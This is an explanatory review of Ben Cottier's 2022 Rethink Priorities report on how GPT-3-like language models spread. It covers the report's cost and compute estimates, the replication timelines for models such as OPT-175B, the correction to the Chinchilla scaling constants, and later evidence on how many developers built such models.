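# Ben Cottier's 2022 report on what the spread of large language models means for AI governance

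## What did Cottier study, and how?

In December 2022 Ben Cottier, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published *Implications of large language model diffusion for AI governance*. The report covers the spread of AI technology from the organisations that first build it to everyone else, and what anyone could usefully do about it. It is the seventh of nine posts in the Rethink Priorities sequence *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Most of the sequence describes who managed to build something similar to GPT-3 after the company OpenAI announced that language model in May 2020, how long they took and what they spent. Cottier gave one post each to access, replication, the drivers of diffusion and publication decisions before turning to advice in the seventh. This account of the recommendations relies on Cottier's own summary of the sequence, which condenses them.

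Rethink Priorities opens the sequence by asking how transformative AI, or the means of producing it, might spread among companies, states, institutions and even individuals. Cottier uses Holden Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because no such AI existed in 2022, Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3 instead.

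### GPT-3 and what goes into a model

GPT-3 is a neural network that OpenAI trained to predict text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Its behaviour depends on 175 billion learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Researchers count the arithmetic used to learn them in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A standard approximation of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3.15E+23 FLOP (315 followed by 21 zeros). The usual estimate is 3.14E+23.

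Developers often pretrain a model on a broad body of text and then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights through further training on a narrower task. GPT-3 often did not need fine-tuning. A user could put a few worked examples of a new task into the prompt, and the model would follow their pattern without any change to its weights.

OpenAI kept those weights private and offered access through an API, which let customers send text to the company's servers and receive GPT-3's output. Customers could also fine-tune the model, but only on OpenAI's terms. Someone who holds a model's weights can run it independently and alter it at will, given the hardware. The hardware requirement is substantial for a model of GPT-3's size. Its 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while Nvidia's A100, the best AI chip on the market when Cottier was writing, had 80 gigabytes of memory.

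Cottier identifies four inputs to building a large language model: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. Compute can mean the number of operations or the hardware that performs them. The speed available per dollar was doubling about every two and a half years, so a fixed budget bought more compute each year. The amount of data matters, partly because models generally turn out worse when training repeats the same examples. Data quality also matters, and Cottier loosely defines it as relevance to the desired abilities combined with diversity. Talent is the average skill of a project's team multiplied by the team's size.

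Cottier counts two different things as algorithmic insights. The first is a new procedure that gets more out of training. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, beat an earlier design's result on one English-to-French translation test with 61 times less compute. The second is knowledge of how to use existing procedures, such as scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a language model's prediction error falls as developers add parameters, data and compute. A developer who trusts a scaling law has good reason to expect that a far larger training run will pay off. Without that knowledge, spending millions of dollars on the run would be a gamble.

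### How a model gets from one developer to another

Cottier uses "artifact" for any product of AI research, whether a trained model, a piece of code, a dataset or an algorithmic insight. Diffusion happens when an actor acquires an artifact that another actor already had, or a close equivalent. This definition is deliberately loose, so a company that trains its own model to do roughly what GPT-3 does counts as a case of diffusion even if it receives no files from anyone else. Cottier preferred "diffusion" to "proliferation" because the latter brings nuclear weapons to mind and suggests that the spread of AI is always bad.

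The simplest route is open publication, where the owner puts the artifact on the internet for anyone to take. Replication is harder. The copier trains a network of identical architecture from scratch to reproduce a particular model, and must come within two percentage points of the original on the benchmarks (standard tests) for which both have scores. Cottier concedes that the two-point threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The copier may also train on the original model's outputs, collected through its API. Researchers call this a model stealing attack, but Cottier counts it as replication because the copier still has to do the training.

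Cottier also counts incremental research as diffusion, where a developer makes a small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better model. He includes it because a laboratory able to improve on GPT-3 could probably have copied it too, so its success is evidence about who could replicate what, and when. There were also few outright copies to study, because large models had become so expensive.

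Such a broad category can include models that would have existed anyway, so Cottier also looks for multiple discovery, where two developers reach the same result independently, usually by drawing on the same earlier work. This helps him judge whether a publication made any difference. Keeping GPT-3 secret would have changed almost nothing if a rival was a month from building an equivalent on its own, but it would have delayed other developers if none was close. Cottier doubts that multiple discovery played a significant part in the spread of GPT-3-like models, though he is less confident of this than of his findings about other mechanisms, because independent discovery is hard to identify from outside.

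Cottier lists leaks, theft and extortion among the mechanisms by which models spread, but left them out of the project. Cottier knew of no case involving a GPT-3-like model, and two people who had worked on security at the AI company Anthropic could not recall a real theft of any machine-learning model. On that basis, Cottier was 80% confident that open publication, replication and incremental research were the most common and most important mechanisms in the cases studied. The figure is reasonable for the period, but it relies on an absence of reports, and a fully successful theft would go unreported. Cottier acknowledged this bias, noting that thieves, unlike AI researchers, don't publicize their work.

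### Why the spread of AI would matter

Shared knowledge could bring transformative AI sooner. Cottier argues that even the leading developer benefits from it, because AI research covers many areas and extra money does not produce insights on schedule, so no single laboratory is likely to make every necessary discovery first.

Diffusion also affects who leads and by how much. Cottier borrows the term "drafting" from racing, where a competitor saves effort by staying close behind another. An AI developer just behind the leader can likewise save effort by adopting the leader's methods, while those further back are less able to understand or use them. Sometimes the follower gets ahead. A laboratory with fewer resources overall, but more expertise in one area, may improve on a published result before its originator does. Cottier expects this closer competition to make developers less willing to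 accept the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building a system that reliably does what people intend. However, a company that only wants to use a capable model has less reason to build its own if it can rent somebody else's.

The number of serious contenders matters for similar reasons, and it still matters after transformative AI is invented. If many developers are close to the front when that happens, many may soon have the technology. Any one of them could then deploy a dangerous system without the others' consent, and agreeing on restraint becomes harder with more parties and more varied interests.

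Cottier grants that diffusion has benefits. Outsiders with comparable technology can scrutinise the leading developers and press them to be careful. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, get realistic models to study. More people can build defences against harmful uses of AI. Cottier's best guess, presented as an intuition, is still that diffusion does net harm under the publication habits of 2022, because more people were working to make AI capable than to make it safe, and because using AI to cause harm seemed easier than using AI to stop it. Cottier says that the sequence mostly leaves weighing the benefits against the harms to later work. Cottier proposes limiting diffusion selectively, by holding back artifacts that add to the danger and spreading others, such as tools that help developers follow good practice when they deploy a model.

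Cottier assumed, without arguing for it, that misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims nobody intended, poses a greater total risk than catastrophic misuse by people, and told readers that the recommendations rest on this assumption. If misuse did cause an existential catastrophe, Cottier thought a single large actor such as a government would most likely be responsible, although diffusion might eventually give tens or even thousands of actors the power to cause one. The assumption about misalignment is one of the reasons Cottier gives for concentrating on who can develop models rather than on who can run them, so a reader more worried about misuse would have reason to weigh the two differently.

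### The case studies

Cottier gave two reasons why the spread of a language model from 2020 might help predict the spread of transformative AI. Diffusion might continue to work in much the same way, especially if transformative AI came within about ten years, and the eventual systems might resemble large language models. The second reason depends on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that more compute and data, applied with essentially current methods, could be enough to produce transformative AI. Even if neither held, Cottier thought the history would still improve people's starting guesses. Cottier also gave a strong reason to doubt the comparison. A simple extrapolation of spending trends put investment in leading AI systems on the order of $1 trillion by 2032, which perhaps only the American and Chinese governments could afford. Projects on that scale would be much harder to copy and probably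 much more secret.

GPT-3 was a convenient choice because an unusual number of people wanted to replicate it, and because Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, had already studied how OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3.

To decide which other models to examine, Cottier defined a "GPT-3-like model" as a dense network trained to predict text with at least 1E+23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total, and enough data to roughly follow the known scaling laws. A dense network uses all of its parts on every input, while some other designs use only certain parts at a time. Compute is an imperfect measure of ability because a careless developer can waste it, but developers have strong financial reasons not to, and prediction error does fall as compute rises. Outsiders can also work out compute from basic facts about training, even for a Chinese model and an English one whose benchmark scores nobody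 can fairly compare.

Cottier filtered an existing database of machine-learning models by these criteria, went through a list of recent Chinese models, and asked people in the field. One of them was Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, an independent research collective that had set out to replicate GPT-3. The survey ran to 1 September 2022 and found 13 models that met the definition.

Cottier studied nine models in depth, not all of them from the 13. Seven, including GPT-3, meet the definition. The other two, the Chinese model PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, do not. Cottier included them because they seemed to come from failed attempts to build a GPT-3-like model, which makes them useful evidence about what stood in the way.

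Rethink Priorities estimates that the research took about 500 hours, including interviews or email exchanges with about 30 experts. About 17 had experience developing large language models, and about 13 worked on AI governance. Few developers of the nine models provided useful information. The exceptions were developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, DeepMind's Gopher and BLOOM, a model from an open international collaboration called BigScience. For the rest, Cottier relied on published papers, other experts and estimates.

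The results went into a public database with details of each model, including its release strategy, training cost, hardware, and what helped or hindered the project. Many entries are estimates with wide margins of error. Cottier usually gives a 90% confidence interval (90% CI), a range judged 90% likely to contain the true value. This range is typically 0.5 to 2 times the central estimate for training compute, and 0.4 to 2.7 times for training cost.

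This was Cottier's first major project in AI governance, after a master's degree in artificial intelligence and about 2,000 hours of research and software work in machine learning. About 14 outside professionals in AI governance read the summaries, and each raised at least one doubt or correction. At Rethink Priorities, Cottier's manager, who was not an expert on the subject, reviewed the whole sequence, and a research assistant, Erich Grunewald, checked three of the posts more closely, including the seventh. Most of the research took place between April and August 2022, so the sequence largely leaves out developments from September onwards.

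Cottier had medium to high confidence in the report's descriptions of what had happened and why, but only low to medium confidence in its forecasts and lessons for governance. Quantitative estimates often span a factor of ten, the cases are few and come from one narrow domain, and many of the main conclusions rest on argument and intuition, with little hard evidence. Cottier wrote that the proposals on data and algorithmic insights were probably worth carrying out, but that the next step should be to consider further whether to do so.

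A reader asked Cottier how much the conclusions depended on the choice of GPT-3, since image generators seemed to have spread much faster. Developers with far fewer resources than OpenAI had soon matched its DALL-E 2 with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Cottier thought compute explained much of the difference, since Stable Diffusion had needed about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and its developers had used newer chips that were up to six times more efficient. Cottier estimated off the cuff that if the language-model cases did not generalise at all, the likelihoods attached to the broader claims would shift by 20 percentage points on average. A downward shift of that size would lower a forecast that Cottier held at 70% to 50%.

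## What slowed the copying of GPT-3, and what sped it up?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 at the end of May 2020. By December, DeepMind had finished training Gopher, which Cottier was 90% confident was the first model to outperform it. Meta's AI research division was the first developer to set out to copy GPT-3 and report success. It released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. In between, Naver in South Korea, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, Microsoft with Nvidia, Inspur and Baidu in China, and Google also produced models. Google's PaLM finished training around November 2021. The models produced in between were all incremental research, and none of their developers made the weights widely available.

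Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, months before OpenAI published it, so OpenAI's real lead over DeepMind was probably closer to 14 months than 7. Copying GPT-3 was also easier for a company like Meta than the 23-month interval suggests. The OPT project took 78 days from its start to a trained model and finished in January 2022, so most of the delay came before Meta began.

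Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, working alone or with universities or state bodies. Money for compute was the main obstacle for everyone else, while the richest laboratories faced a different one.

### Why DeepMind and Google were not first

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power for a GPT-3-like model. In the Rethink Priorities summary, Cottier concludes that they had not realized how useful such a model would be or how predictable the gains from scaling up would be. GPT-3's price fits this explanation. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern pointed out in *Scaling hypothesis* that GPT-3 was expensive for deep learning but cheap by the standards of commercial, scientific or military budgets. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who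 had worked on language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether they would have made it a priority.

DeepMind was paying more attention. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, said that DeepMind had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google took an estimated 18 months after GPT-3's publication to surpass it with PaLM. Cottier concluded that attention to a result matters as much as its publication.

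Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward the work at both DeepMind and Google by six months (90% CI: 1–18 months). To get there, Cottier first asked when people in the field would have expected a model of GPT-3's size, and combined three answers:

- Extending the average trend in training compute gave June 2022, about 25 months after the real date. Cottier gave this 30% of the weight.
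- Allowing for the most expensive models, which often used ten times more compute than the trend, gave July 2020, only two months late. This got half the weight.
- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. This got the remaining 20%.

The weighted average is 11 months. Cottier then cut it to six, because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising and because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. He made the cut by intuition, and the most heavily weighted answer came from reading a chart by eye. Six months is a reasonable guess, but the evidence also fits GPT-3 having made very little difference to either company's schedule.

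Cottier ranks publicity first among the things that sped up diffusion, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source tools. But OpenAI tried to avoid hype in the GPT-3 paper and skipped its usual blog post, and for six weeks Google searches for the model stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak. Searches took off in mid-July 2020, when people with access to the API began posting examples on Twitter, including working software code. Toby Shevlane, who collected about 63,000 tweets from that period, found that the most popular came from early users showing off the model's programming.

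This is good evidence that demonstrations made GPT-3 famous, but much weaker evidence that its fame changed what other laboratories built. DeepMind's researchers, for example, hardly needed Twitter to learn about GPT-3. Cottier could not separate the effect of the hype from that of the paper, or from insiders' knowledge of the model before publication, and he was very uncertain whether hype had strongly influenced any particular leading developer.

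### What OPT-175B cost, and whether it was a copy

Meta spent far less than OpenAI had, according to Cottier's estimates:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M (90% CI: $5M–$33M) | $1.7M (90% CI: $1.5M–$2.3M) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49M (90% CI: $15M–$130M) | $6M (90% CI: $4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
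| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The second row is less certain than the first because it relies on Cottier's assumption that a project uses two to five times as much compute in total as in its final run. That range is based on intuition and one industry researcher's opinion.

Cottier attributes the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run mainly to better chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the newer A100, which by 2022 cost about the same to rent. Cottier gets the figure of up to six times better efficiency by multiplying the A100's advantage in peak speed (312 trillion operations a second against 125) by its advantage in memory (80 gigabytes against 32), each of which is about 2.5 times. But extra memory doesn't let a chip do more operations per second. It lets a developer hold the model on fewer chips, which mostly helps by reducing the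 time they spend waiting for one another.

Cottier later added, in reply to a reader, that OpenAI reportedly got only 21% of its chips' peak speed during training, while Meta got 47%. Higher peak speed and better utilisation together make the same computation about 5.6 times cheaper, which accounts for most of the fall in cost without counting memory separately. Cottier thought the chips mattered more than the utilisation, and warned that developers may measure utilisation differently.

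The comparison is fair only if Meta's model was equivalent to GPT-3, which is doubtful. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across the 14 benchmarks with results for both, so it only just met Cottier's definition of a replication. Readers objected that people who used both models found OPT-175B much worse, and one said that practitioners rated it below even the far smaller GPT-NeoX-20B. A possible defence is that OpenAI had improved GPT-3 since 2020, so users in 2022 were comparing OPT-175B with a better model than the one Meta had tried to copy. Cottier found that the OPT paper's benchmark comparison mostly used OpenAI's original 2020 scores, but this doesn't show which version of GPT-3 the disappointed users had in mind.

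Cottier accepted the objection. In January 2023 he added a note saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall, and that if he were starting again, he probably would not count OPT-175B as a successful replication. He left the rest of the text unchanged.

Without OPT-175B, the survey contains no successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, and 23 months becomes a minimum. The first model of similar quality whose weights outsiders could obtain may then be GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University announced in August 2022, 26 months after GPT-3. Cottier thought GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3, but he had investigated for about two hours and relied on three benchmarks that its developers may have chosen to make it look good. The correction has less effect on the finding about who could build such a model, because Gopher and PaLM were clearly good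 enough.

### How far money can replace skill

An experienced team wastes less compute, so it can train the same model on a smaller budget. Cottier put this into a simple formula:

Budget = K × Q × P × D / U

Q is the compute used in the final run, and P is the rental price per operation when the chips run at full speed. U is utilisation, the fraction of full speed the team achieves. D is the fraction of the listed rental price the team pays. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute used in the final run, so a team that needs many trial runs has a high K.

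GPT-3's training compute, Q, was 3.14E+23 FLOP. Google Cloud charged $2.934 an hour for an A100, which makes Q × P about $0.82 million. Dividing that by the budget gives the minimum value of U / (K × D), which Cottier calls the talent factor.

| Compute budget | Talent factor needed | Values that would achieve it | Who could do it, in Cottier's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | 0.82 | U = 0.5, K = 2, D = 0.3 | Only the top AI laboratories |
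| $3M | 0.27 | U = 0.4, K = 4, D = 0.35 | A start-up with $10M in capital and four engineers, each with a year's experience of billion-parameter models |
| $10M | 0.082 | U = 0.3, K = 5, D = 0.63 | Four people with two years' experience of such models between them |

The 0.3 in the first row is Cottier's assumption about what compute costs a company that owns its chips. The 0.63 in the last row is Google's price for customers who commit to a year.

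In his looser headline version, Cottier estimated that a leading laboratory could have produced a GPT-3 equivalent by May 2022 for about $2 million (90% CI: $0.5M–$5M), and the group of four for about $10 million (90% CI: $3M–$30M). He was more than 80% confident that Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI belonged in the first category, and gave Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Baidu a more than 10% chance of belonging. He was 70% confident that the model's implications were roughly right.

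"Talent factor" is a slightly misleading name, since D mostly measures wealth. The values in the first row give a talent factor almost nine times higher than those in the last, and cheaper hardware alone accounts for a twofold difference. Cottier justified including it by saying that the most skilled teams tend to work at companies that own data centres. That is generally true, but it means the formula can't be used to separate a team's skill from its wealth.

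EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B team achieved a U of about 0.38 and spent two thirds of its compute on the final run. That gives a K of 1.5, better than the 2 that Cottier assumed for a top laboratory. At the one-year rental price, those figures correspond to a budget of about $2.1 million for a model of GPT-3's size. Two people did most of the work. One of them, Stella Biderman, cautioned that the group had already trained several smaller models and "probably got a bit lucky". A model of GPT-3's size, nearly nine times larger, would also have brought new engineering problems. Still, the case suggests that a small group with the right experience could come closer to the big laboratories than the table implies.

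### A smaller model trained on more text

A developer in late 2022 also had a better recipe. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on only 1.7 tokens for each parameter. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported from experiments with more than 400 models that this was far too few. For a given amount of compute, a smaller model trained on more text would do better. They trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it, and fitted a formula to their results:

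L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / T^0.28

L is the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of training tokens. The first term is error that scaling cannot remove. The other two shrink as the model and its dataset grow.

Cottier calculated a predicted loss of 2.0025 for GPT-3 from its 175 billion parameters (N) and 300 billion tokens (T). He found that a model could reach the same loss with the least compute (6 × N × T) by using 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens, which takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 used about three times as much. He estimated that the final training run for the smaller model would cost only $0.29 million (90% CI: $0.12M–$0.78M) on the developer's own hardware.

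The formula turned out to have the wrong constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data on 240 of DeepMind's models from the colours and positions of points in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. There were two causes. DeepMind's paper had rounded the constants too much, and its fitting program had stopped before finding the best values, which DeepMind's researchers confirmed. The new fit is:

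L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / T^0.3658

With these numbers, Cottier's calculation gives GPT-3 a predicted loss of 2.0085. The model that matches this loss with the least compute has 41 billion parameters and is trained on 0.78 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.92E+23 FLOP. The compute saving therefore falls from three times to 1.6 times. Rounding explains part of the gap, since DeepMind's own unrounded constants give a saving of 2.4 times.

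The ratio of tokens to parameters is a useful check. Cottier's solution has 78 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about 20, and DeepMind's other two methods also gave roughly 20. The new constants give 19. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the ratio stays near 20 even though DeepMind's paper leaves the models' sizes ambiguous by up to 15%. Their result isn't wholly independent, because they used the same fitting code as Besiroglu and colleagues, but the smaller saving is clearly the better estimate.

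The correction weakens Cottier's claim that a group like EleutherAI could probably replicate GPT-3 by December 2022 if it gathered enough text. EleutherAI had already trained GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, so a 15-billion-parameter model looked well within its abilities. A 41-billion-parameter model would have been twice the size of anything it had trained. It would also have needed two to four times as much compute as GPT-NeoX-20B, depending on which of Cottier's two figures for that model is right (9.3E+22 or 5E+22 FLOP). Cottier also used the threefold saving to forecast how many new developers would appear.

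Neither version proves that the smaller model would be as useful as GPT-3, because two models with equal loss can perform differently on particular tasks. Cottier's best evidence that the method works is AlexaTM 20B, which has roughly the size and amount of data he calculated and beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks.

### Who lacked compute, and who provided it

Cottier judged compute to be the largest obstacle for developers outside the richest companies, and expertise the second largest. Every successful project had $1 million to $10 million available for compute. He estimated that compute in an average project cost 16 times as much as salaries (90% CI: 3–81 times) and 31 times as much as collecting a raw dataset like GPT-3's (90% CI: 7–97 times). Cottier acknowledged that salaries understate how hard it is to find the right people. Only teams of ten or more succeeded, with the possible exception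 of BLOOM. One researcher thought universities' main difficulty was hiring engineers who could spread training over many machines.

The evidence from the two failed attempts is mixed. The developers of PanGu-α built a model with more parameters than GPT-3 but trained it on only about 40 billion tokens. Cottier thought it about equally likely that they had run out of time, run out of money or hit a technical fault, so the attempt is weak evidence for a shortage of compute.

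EleutherAI's case is stronger, but people disagree about it. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if its sponsor, the cloud company CoreWeave, had offered more chips. CoreWeave had a limited budget and was buying during a chip shortage. After reading a draft, Black put the chance that the group had the necessary talent at 40–50%. Cottier's own confidence is unclear, since he gave 65% in one post and "more than 20%" in another. One participant said instead that EleutherAI could have trained a full-size equivalent but many of its members chose not to.

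Both accounts may be partly true, because people who expect the chips to arrive late have a reason to lose interest. But if the members could have had the compute and turned it down, the best-documented failure is weak evidence that compute was a barrier. Cottier's conclusion would then depend mainly on the cost estimates and on the fact that only well-funded developers succeeded.

Sponsors covered the cost of computing for some groups. CoreWeave charged EleutherAI nothing because it wanted someone to test its new hardware and show it what customers training large models would need. Google had previously lent the group chips through a free research programme, though not enough for a model of GPT-3's size. Two French research agencies, CNRS and GENCI, gave BigScience about €3 million of computing time to train BLOOM. Cottier noted that sponsorship in the West had so far only helped smaller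 developers catch up to where leading laboratories had been in 2020.

### How published tools and details add up

A model like GPT-3 is too large for one chip, so its developer has to divide the work among hundreds or thousands. The developer can split the calculations within a layer of the network, put different layers on different chips, or give copies of the model different batches of text, and usually has to combine all three. OpenAI did not release its software for this, but in April 2021 Nvidia's researchers published a paper explaining how to combine the methods and an updated version of their free program Megatron-LM. The developers of OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs' model), GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all used it. Black found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft, frustrating, but was glad to have them.

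Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade. One developer keeps its model closed while others publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, until somebody can combine enough of the pieces to build an equivalent. On a five-point scale of how much each had sped up diffusion, Cottier gave software tools a five, details accumulated from research papers a four, and smaller models and datasets a three each. Smaller models scored lower because a developer still has to train the large one from scratch, and papers usually described the design anyway.

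OpenAI's paper also contributed to the cascade by listing GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. EleutherAI copied them instead of searching for its own. Cottier estimated that this saved the group a month (90% CI: 0–3 months), and that publishing such settings generally cuts the compute needed for a replication by 8% (90% CI: 1–20%). The lack of open-source training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months (90% CI: 1–6 months), and the lack of a ready-made dataset and the code to prepare one delayed it by another four weeks (90% CI: 1–10 weeks). Meta had more engineers, so the lack of code delayed it by only about two weeks (90% CI: 1–6 weeks). These are rough guesses, but the time saved or lost was small compared with the two years it took for anyone to release a model like GPT-3. The estimates also suggest that withholding code and data hinders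 small groups much more than large companies.

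## Why does the report put compute first, and has compute remained the barrier?

In the Rethink Priorities summary, Cottier says that steering diffusion should delay transformative AI and reduce the number of developers in contention to build it. It should also help the more favourable developers take, keep or extend the lead, ideally without making the technology arrive sooner. To reduce the risks of concentrating development in this way, he wants some research, mainly on alignment, to continue elsewhere and outsiders to scrutinise the leading developers.

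These aims partly conflict. An obstacle that shuts out small developers will usually also shut out the universities and independent groups that might scrutinise the large ones. Cottier proposes limiting access "differentially", meaning more tightly where access adds to the danger.

Cottier thinks compute deserves more attention than the other two technological inputs to AI, data and algorithmic insights. He expects scaling up compute to remain crucial to progress even if the way people build AI changes a great deal, and he considers compute the easiest of the three to govern. The second claim is plausible because a chip is a physical object, and selling it to one buyer keeps it from another, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an idea at almost no cost. The ranking does not include talent, the second largest obstacle in the case studies.

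Cottier puts compute first but proposes no measures to address it. Earlier work had already explored such measures, and he preferred to promote ideas he thought people were neglecting.

Cottier thought the very high cost of training and developers' decisions to keep weights private had together limited the spread of GPT-3-like models. If training became cheap while weights stayed private, he expected diffusion to be harder to limit overall, and information security and restraint in publishing algorithmic insights to matter more. It is a bigger problem for anyone relying on compute to limit diffusion if training stays expensive but somebody publishes the weights, because one organisation pays for the training and everyone else needs only enough hardware to run the model.

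### Limiting training or limiting use

A policy on compute could target the hardware that trains models or the hardware that runs them. Cottier favoured acting on development, partly because deployment looked so much cheaper. He estimated what it would cost to use a model of GPT-3's size in several ways:

| Use | Compute cost |
|---|---|
| Generate 150 million English words in a day with BLOOM | $240 |
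| Produce as much text as 1% of Twitter's output for a year | $160,000 (90% CI: $88,000–$260,000) |
| Make a million software developers 1–10% more productive for a year | $2M (90% CI: $260,000–$8.4M) |
| The largest viable deployment | $2.6M (90% CI: $950,000–$6.2M) |

Cottier estimated that the largest deployment would cost 20% of the compute cost of developing the model (90% CI: 10–68%). The percentage depends heavily on the project chosen for comparison. By his estimates, the deployment's $2.6 million cost is 43% of what Meta spent on compute for OPT-175B, but only 5% of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3.

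In February 2023 Cottier changed his mind and said he now thought the largest and most commercially successful language models used much more compute in deployment than in development. Facebook had reported devoting 70% of its AI power capacity to running models, 20% to training them and 10% to experiments. Google had reported that running models took about three fifths of its machine-learning energy. By these figures, running models took roughly 1.5 to 2.3 times as much power or energy as everything else. But the figures cover whole companies and many kinds of model, and they don't measure compute directly. They suggest that Cottier's original estimate was too low, but they are weaker evidence of how far off it was.

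Cottier replied that training remains the greater barrier because its costs come up front and are close to all-or-nothing, while a developer can expand deployment gradually.

This is right as an account of who can build a model. A company can serve a few customers and use the revenue to serve more, but it has to finish training before it has anything to sell. Developers' later practice strengthens the point. In an August 2025 entry in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reported that recent models had trained on 20 times more data per parameter than the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend. Training this way takes more compute to reach a given loss, but it produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Heavy use therefore gives developers a reason to spend more on training so that they can spend less on running the model.

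The reply is much weaker as a reason to neglect deployment. Once a model's weights are public, someone else has already paid the up-front cost, and smooth scaling means a malicious user can start small. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best AI systems within a year. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

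No plausible limit on hardware would prevent a use that cheap, but limits could still restrain very large deployments. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025) that a developer's compute also determines how many copies of a model it can run. Governments that controlled access to large clusters could therefore respond to harm from mass deployment as well as monitor training. Cottier's argument gives good reason to address development first, but it does not justify addressing development alone.

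### How many developers followed

Cottier also forecast how many more developers would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024, which gives a way to test how strong a barrier compute was. About ten had done so by August 2022. The Chinchilla recipe seemed to cut the compute needed by a factor of three, and Cottier guessed that roughly ten times as many developers could afford the lower price, because far more organisations have moderate sums of money than very large ones. This implied about 100 more developers, which he reduced to 20, by intuition, to allow for the shortage of skilled people.

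Multiplying by ten is generous, because it implies that halving the price more than quadruples the number of developers able to pay. The forecast also relied on a saving that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected from threefold to about 1.6-fold. With the corrected saving, the same rule gives about 27 more developers before Cottier's reduction for talent and about five after it.

Many more models appeared than that would suggest. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, written for Epoch AI, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted every model they could find that was trained with more than 1E+23 FLOP, the threshold in Cottier's definition. Cottier helped with the search. By the end of March 2024 they had confirmed 81 models, 42 of them released in 2023, and listed another 86 that might qualify. At December 2023 cloud prices, a training run at the threshold cost hundreds of thousands of dollars,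 which a modest company could afford.

But Cottier's forecast was about developers, and one developer can release many models. Meta alone had released a dozen with downloadable weights. Rahman and colleagues did not try to count the organisations that could build models at this scale, but a minimum can be worked out from their account. They name five developers that had built none of the 13 models that met Cottier's definition in 2022: Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and Baichuan in China, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Huawei had helped to build PanGu-α, but that model fell short of the definition. They also found models from Finland, Germany, Japan and Russia. None of the 13 came from those countries, so each adds at least one developer. That makes at least nine, though some of them may have built their models before the forecast without Cottier noticing.

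The true number is almost certainly higher. A later and fuller count by Epoch AI found about 170 models from the United States and 81 from China by August 2024. If there had been exactly 20 newcomers, as Cottier forecast, about 30 developers would have had to produce all of these models, an average of more than eight each. A few companies produced that many, but a typical developer is unlikely to have done so, and the forecast was therefore probably too low. The comparison is inexact because Epoch AI's totals include image generators and other models outside Cottier's definition. The totals also don't show whether the number of newcomers came close to 100.

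The kind of organisation building these models changed much less. Companies working alone built 71 of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues confirmed. Universities built two by themselves and six with companies, and government institutions built two. Cottier's finding that GPT-3-like models came almost entirely from industry was still broadly true two years later, even though the price had fallen enough for many more companies to afford one.

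### Cheaper training and a moving frontier

More developers reached GPT-3's level, but they were not necessarily catching up with the leaders. Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to explain why. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training. It rises when chips get cheaper and when better algorithms need fewer calculations.

When efficiency rises, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer can get more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). Suppose one laboratory spends $100 million on training and another spends $10 million, and efficiency doubles. The smaller laboratory can now train what used to cost $20 million, and the larger one can train what used to cost $200 million. If some ability previously required $15 million, the smaller laboratory has gained it,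 although the larger one still spends ten times as much.

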